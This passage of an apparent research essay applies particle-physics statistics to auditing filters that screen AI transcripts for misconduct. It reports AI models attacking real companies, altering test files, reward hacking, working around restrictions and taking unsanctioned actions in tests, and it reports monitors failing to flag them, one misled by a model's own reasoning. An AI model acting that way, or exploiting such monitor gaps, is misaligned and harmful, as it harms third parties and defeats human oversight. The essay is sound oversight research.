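The rest of the example uses a 1% rate at each length. The auditor now draws 3,000 of the 999,000 unread transcripts at random. At an average of 2,800 tokens, reading them takes about 420 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for one person. Suppose none contains misconduct. If a fraction m of the unread transcripts did contain it, the chance of this result would be (1 − m)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

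m ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

So the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the filter missed fewer than about 1,000 cases. Since people confirmed only 100 cases, the filter's efficiency could still be as low as 9%. Lowering the limit to 100 missed cases would require reading about 30,000 transcripts and finding no missed cases.

Random review can reveal what was lost at any step, including kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to list. It works only if the misconduct is fairly common and the reviewer can recognise it. A reviewer who reads only the text may miss misconduct that shows mainly in the activations, so reviewers also need the tools for examining internals.

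An AI reviewer can extend the sample. Suppose it can recognise half of the cases it encounters, reads 300,000 of the unread transcripts and finds no cases. The limit on missed cases then falls from 1,000 to about 20. If the reviewer also raises a false alarm on 0.5% of transcripts, people have to spend about 210 hours checking 1,500 of them. That would be well worth the time, but the lower limit applies only if the reviewer can recognise half of the cases of every kind of misconduct.

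Anthropic used AI graders heavily to analyse its incidents and couldn't check all their outputs by hand. It was most confident in comparisons between conditions and advised caution about absolute rates from a single grader. An auditor who needs an absolute number of missed cases should therefore have people recheck some of the transcripts the AI reviewer passed as harmless.

### Weighting the near misses

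An auditor can also read more transcripts where misses seem likely and weight the results, as physicists do with prescaled triggers. Suppose the auditor divides the unread transcripts into three groups and reads 2,900 in all, about as much work as before.

| Group | Transcripts | Read | Cases found | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 12 | 120 |
| Flagged, then removed by the AI | 9,000 | 900 | 5 | 50 |
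| Everything else | 980,000 | 1,000 | 0 | fewer than about 2,900 |

Each case in the first two groups counts for ten, so the auditor estimates 170 missed cases there, with a statistical error of about 41. A plain random sample of 3,000 transcripts would include only about 57 from these groups and have a 60% chance of containing none of the 170 cases.

The flagging threshold excluded many cases before they reached the AI. The estimated rate of misconduct was 1.5% among flagged transcripts and still 1.2% just below the threshold, so a lower threshold would find many more cases. The same is true of a trigger whose threshold lies on the steep part of its turn-on curve. The AI kept two thirds of the misconduct that reached it, removing 50 of about 150 cases.

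The extra detail makes the estimate for everything else somewhat less certain, raising its upper limit from about 1,000 cases to about 2,900. A single case found in that group would count as 980 cases, more than all the others combined.

The chance of finding misconduct also depends on how the auditor samples the removed transcripts. If all 50 cases were in one cluster and the auditor read every transcript in a random tenth of the clusters, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none of them. Drawing individual transcripts from every cluster avoids this, but it can still miss a few cases hidden among many harmless transcripts. If a cluster contains 200 transcripts and three are misconduct, a random sample of 20 has only a 27% chance of including any of the three.

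### Cases known from behaviour

Auditors can also use a version of tag-and-probe. The tag is misconduct that investigators have confirmed from behaviour, such as a deleted database or an altered test file, and the auditor checks whether the internal filter would have flagged it. If the filter flags 45 of 60 confirmed cases, its efficiency for cases like these is 75%, with a statistical error of about 6 percentage points. This takes little extra work because the investigators have already confirmed the cases. Reward hacking would be a good place to start, since Goodfire already has internal probes for it and logs can confirm some cases without the probes.

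The method reveals misconduct that left outside evidence but produced too weak an internal signal for the filter to flag. It overestimates the filter's efficiency if the cases that come to light also have the strongest internal signals. For example, a careless model might leave obvious evidence and have an active feature for wrongdoing, while a careful one might show neither.

Anthropic has run this kind of test on filters that read text. It took three of the known incidents and calculated what share of the model's actions each filter would have flagged or blocked. The third incident in the comparison involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic reports:

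| Filter | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | about 1% | about 50% during the attack | enough to flag the incident |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | about 50% | not reported | none |

Mythos 5's written reasoning led the offline monitor to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The research model's reasoning had the opposite effect, because the monitor caught that incident only after the model identified the harm in writing. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents. An auditor who tested on only one of them would have drawn the wrong lesson about whether monitors should read a model's reasoning.

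Investigators must be able to confirm a tag without using the filter, so beliefs are unsuitable as tags. Anthropic identified 234 actions for which Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated. For 44 of them (19%), an NLA described the environment as real. Nobody knows for how many of the 234 actions the model represented the environment as real, so 19% can't be taken as the NLA's efficiency.

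### Planted cases

If confirmed cases are scarce, the auditor can plant some. Suppose an auditor hides 100 transcripts of known misconduct among the million, and human readers identify 60 of them. The whole process then has an efficiency of 60% for cases like these, with an error of about 5 percentage points. The test covers both the AI that removes clusters and the human readers, who must not know which cases are planted, so it can reveal losses that separate tests of each step would miss.

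Models can produce the planted transcripts. When Anthropic recreated features of its incidents in simulated security exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, which would supply about 120 transcripts. These might resemble natural misconduct more closely than the output of a model trained to misbehave. But in every harmful run Anthropic reviewed, the model treated something about the situation as fake. A filter could catch all of these transcripts and still miss misconduct by a model that correctly treated its target as real. Steinhardt proposes training an AI to find the rare situations in which a model shows a chosen behaviour. This could eventually produce more varied test cases.

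Physicists correct their simulations with a scale factor, and auditors could do the same. Suppose the filter flags 90% of planted cases of file tampering but only 75% of confirmed natural ones, which gives a scale factor of 0.83. If the filter also flags 60% of planted cases of bribery, for which there are no natural examples, the corrected estimate for natural bribery is 50%. This is probably better than the uncorrected 60%. But the correction assumes that planting makes both kinds of misconduct easier to detect by the same factor, and the tests on model organisms give little reason to expect that.

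### Small records of everything

CMS keeps summaries of events that it can't store in full, and an auditor can likewise keep a summary of every transcript. The auditor could save three numbers for each of 100 probes: the highest activation, its position, and the share of tokens with activations above a moderate level. At two bytes per number, this takes 600 bytes per transcript, or 600 megabytes for the million transcripts.

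Such records would help when someone later discovers a kind of misconduct that the filter wasn't designed to detect. If investigators found a model that was mildly evasive throughout long sessions, the auditor could search every discarded transcript for a moderate signal on many tokens, which the maximum alone doesn't capture. The search takes little human time until there are results to read.

The records can be much cruder than CMS's summaries, because the auditor can use them to pick out promising transcripts and then recompute the full activations for those. But the records can't reveal a concept that none of the 100 probes detects. Saving each transcript's largest SAE reconstruction error might help the auditor find activations that the known features describe badly, although many of those errors would probably be harmless.

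### Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts

The September assessment also describes a very large filter that Anthropic could test against known cases. In July, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The AI agent it used to find these transcripts missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, scanned it, and found a fourth incident.

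The fourth incident was missing because of how Anthropic chose the transcripts to scan, so rereading a random sample of the 141,000 could not have revealed it. The mistake was discovered when Anthropic had to assemble the transcripts again for somebody else. Other auditors could copy this check with little effort by having two people compile the list of transcripts independently.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including logs from training and from tests unrelated to security. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This result supports this kind of text search, but because the scan covered transcripts rather than activations, it doesn't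 show how efficient a filter on internals would be.

Four out of four is encouraging, but it is a small sample. If the scan had an efficiency ε for incidents of this kind, and its chances of finding each were independent, the chance of finding all four would be ε⁴. Setting that to 5% gives

ε = 0.05^(1/4) = 0.47

so at 95% confidence the result shows only that the efficiency is at least 47%. The absence of new finds adds some evidence. If there had been two more incidents as easy to find as the known four, the chance of finding exactly the known four could not have exceeded 2.2%, whatever the scan's efficiency.

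The phrase "as easy to find" is a problem because all four incidents happened in exercises built by the same partner, and an earlier search had already found three of them. Anthropic also knew about all four when it ran the larger scan. An incident in a different setting, or one whose transcript didn't record the addresses the model contacted, could be much harder to find.

The search for signs of internet access was still a sensible first stage. A model that attacks an outside system will usually leave an address in its transcript, so Anthropic had a reason, independent of the four examples, to expect the search to miss few incidents. Random review would have been a poor substitute. If reviewers had read 3,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage dropped and found nothing, they still couldn't have ruled out as many as about 470,000 missed incidents.

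Anthropic's claim of "no other cases" in the scan depended on a severity threshold, as a later disclosure shows. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic considers these significantly less severe, so they don't contradict its claim.

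Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes AISI tests in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI found these runs itself, so they would also be useful tags for testing Anthropic's filters. If a filter caught all nine, the lower limit on its efficiency would be 72% instead of 47%, though nine runs of the same exercise are hardly independent.

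### Whether reviewers should spend their time on discards

In the imagined audit, reading discards finds much less misconduct per hour than reading what the filter selected:

| Transcripts read | Hours | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and kept | 140 | 100 |
| Just below the threshold | 140 | 12 |
| Removed by the AI | 126 | 5 |
| Everything else | 140 | 0 |

Anyone who wants to find and fix as many problems as possible will object to the last row, because people who can interpret a model's internals are scarce and 140 hours is most of a month's work for one of them. Targeted work also has a good record. Researchers found Claude's mistranslated training data by examining five transcripts with replies in the wrong language, rather than random ones.

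In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for practical results and conclude that partial understanding is often enough. They describe how Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now chooses specific safety problems, tries the simplest methods first and measures progress on concrete tasks. They believe their 2024 research on SAEs went too slowly because they judged it by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations, without knowing how much error was acceptable. The best method for suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested used a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

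Their argument is about research priorities, but it also applies to reviewers' time. An auditor who follows it would choose a known danger, build a good detector and read what it flags. Lindsey attributes the similar shift at Anthropic partly to a growing need to investigate incidents like those above.

The four severe incidents were so rare that only a search for something specific could realistically have found them. They occurred in seven runs, and a random sample of 3,000 from the 481 million transcripts would have had about one chance in 23,000 of including any of them.

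But targeted tests had failed earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe, and that it had never tested a security exercise with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark but fail on real deception. They advise researchers to keep asking what their chosen measure would miss. An auditor who never reads what the filter discards has little evidence of what it misses.

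A commenter on the post objects that nobody can plan for the most important breakthroughs, citing Newton and Darwin. This supports letting curious researchers follow odd findings more than it supports random review. Nanda and colleagues allow such exploration, with a limit of about two weeks and a practical test at the end. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

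How auditors should divide their reading time depends on what they intend to claim. To find more problems, it makes sense to read the flagged transcripts first and then those just below the threshold. To claim that a fault is absent or rare, they also need to read a random sample of everything else. Auditors with 1,000 hours who set aside 15% for this sample, the share of bandwidth ATLAS gave its support triggers, could read about 1,070 discarded transcripts. If they found no faults, they could conclude with 95% confidence that any fault they would recognise was present in at most about 0.3% of the discarded transcripts.
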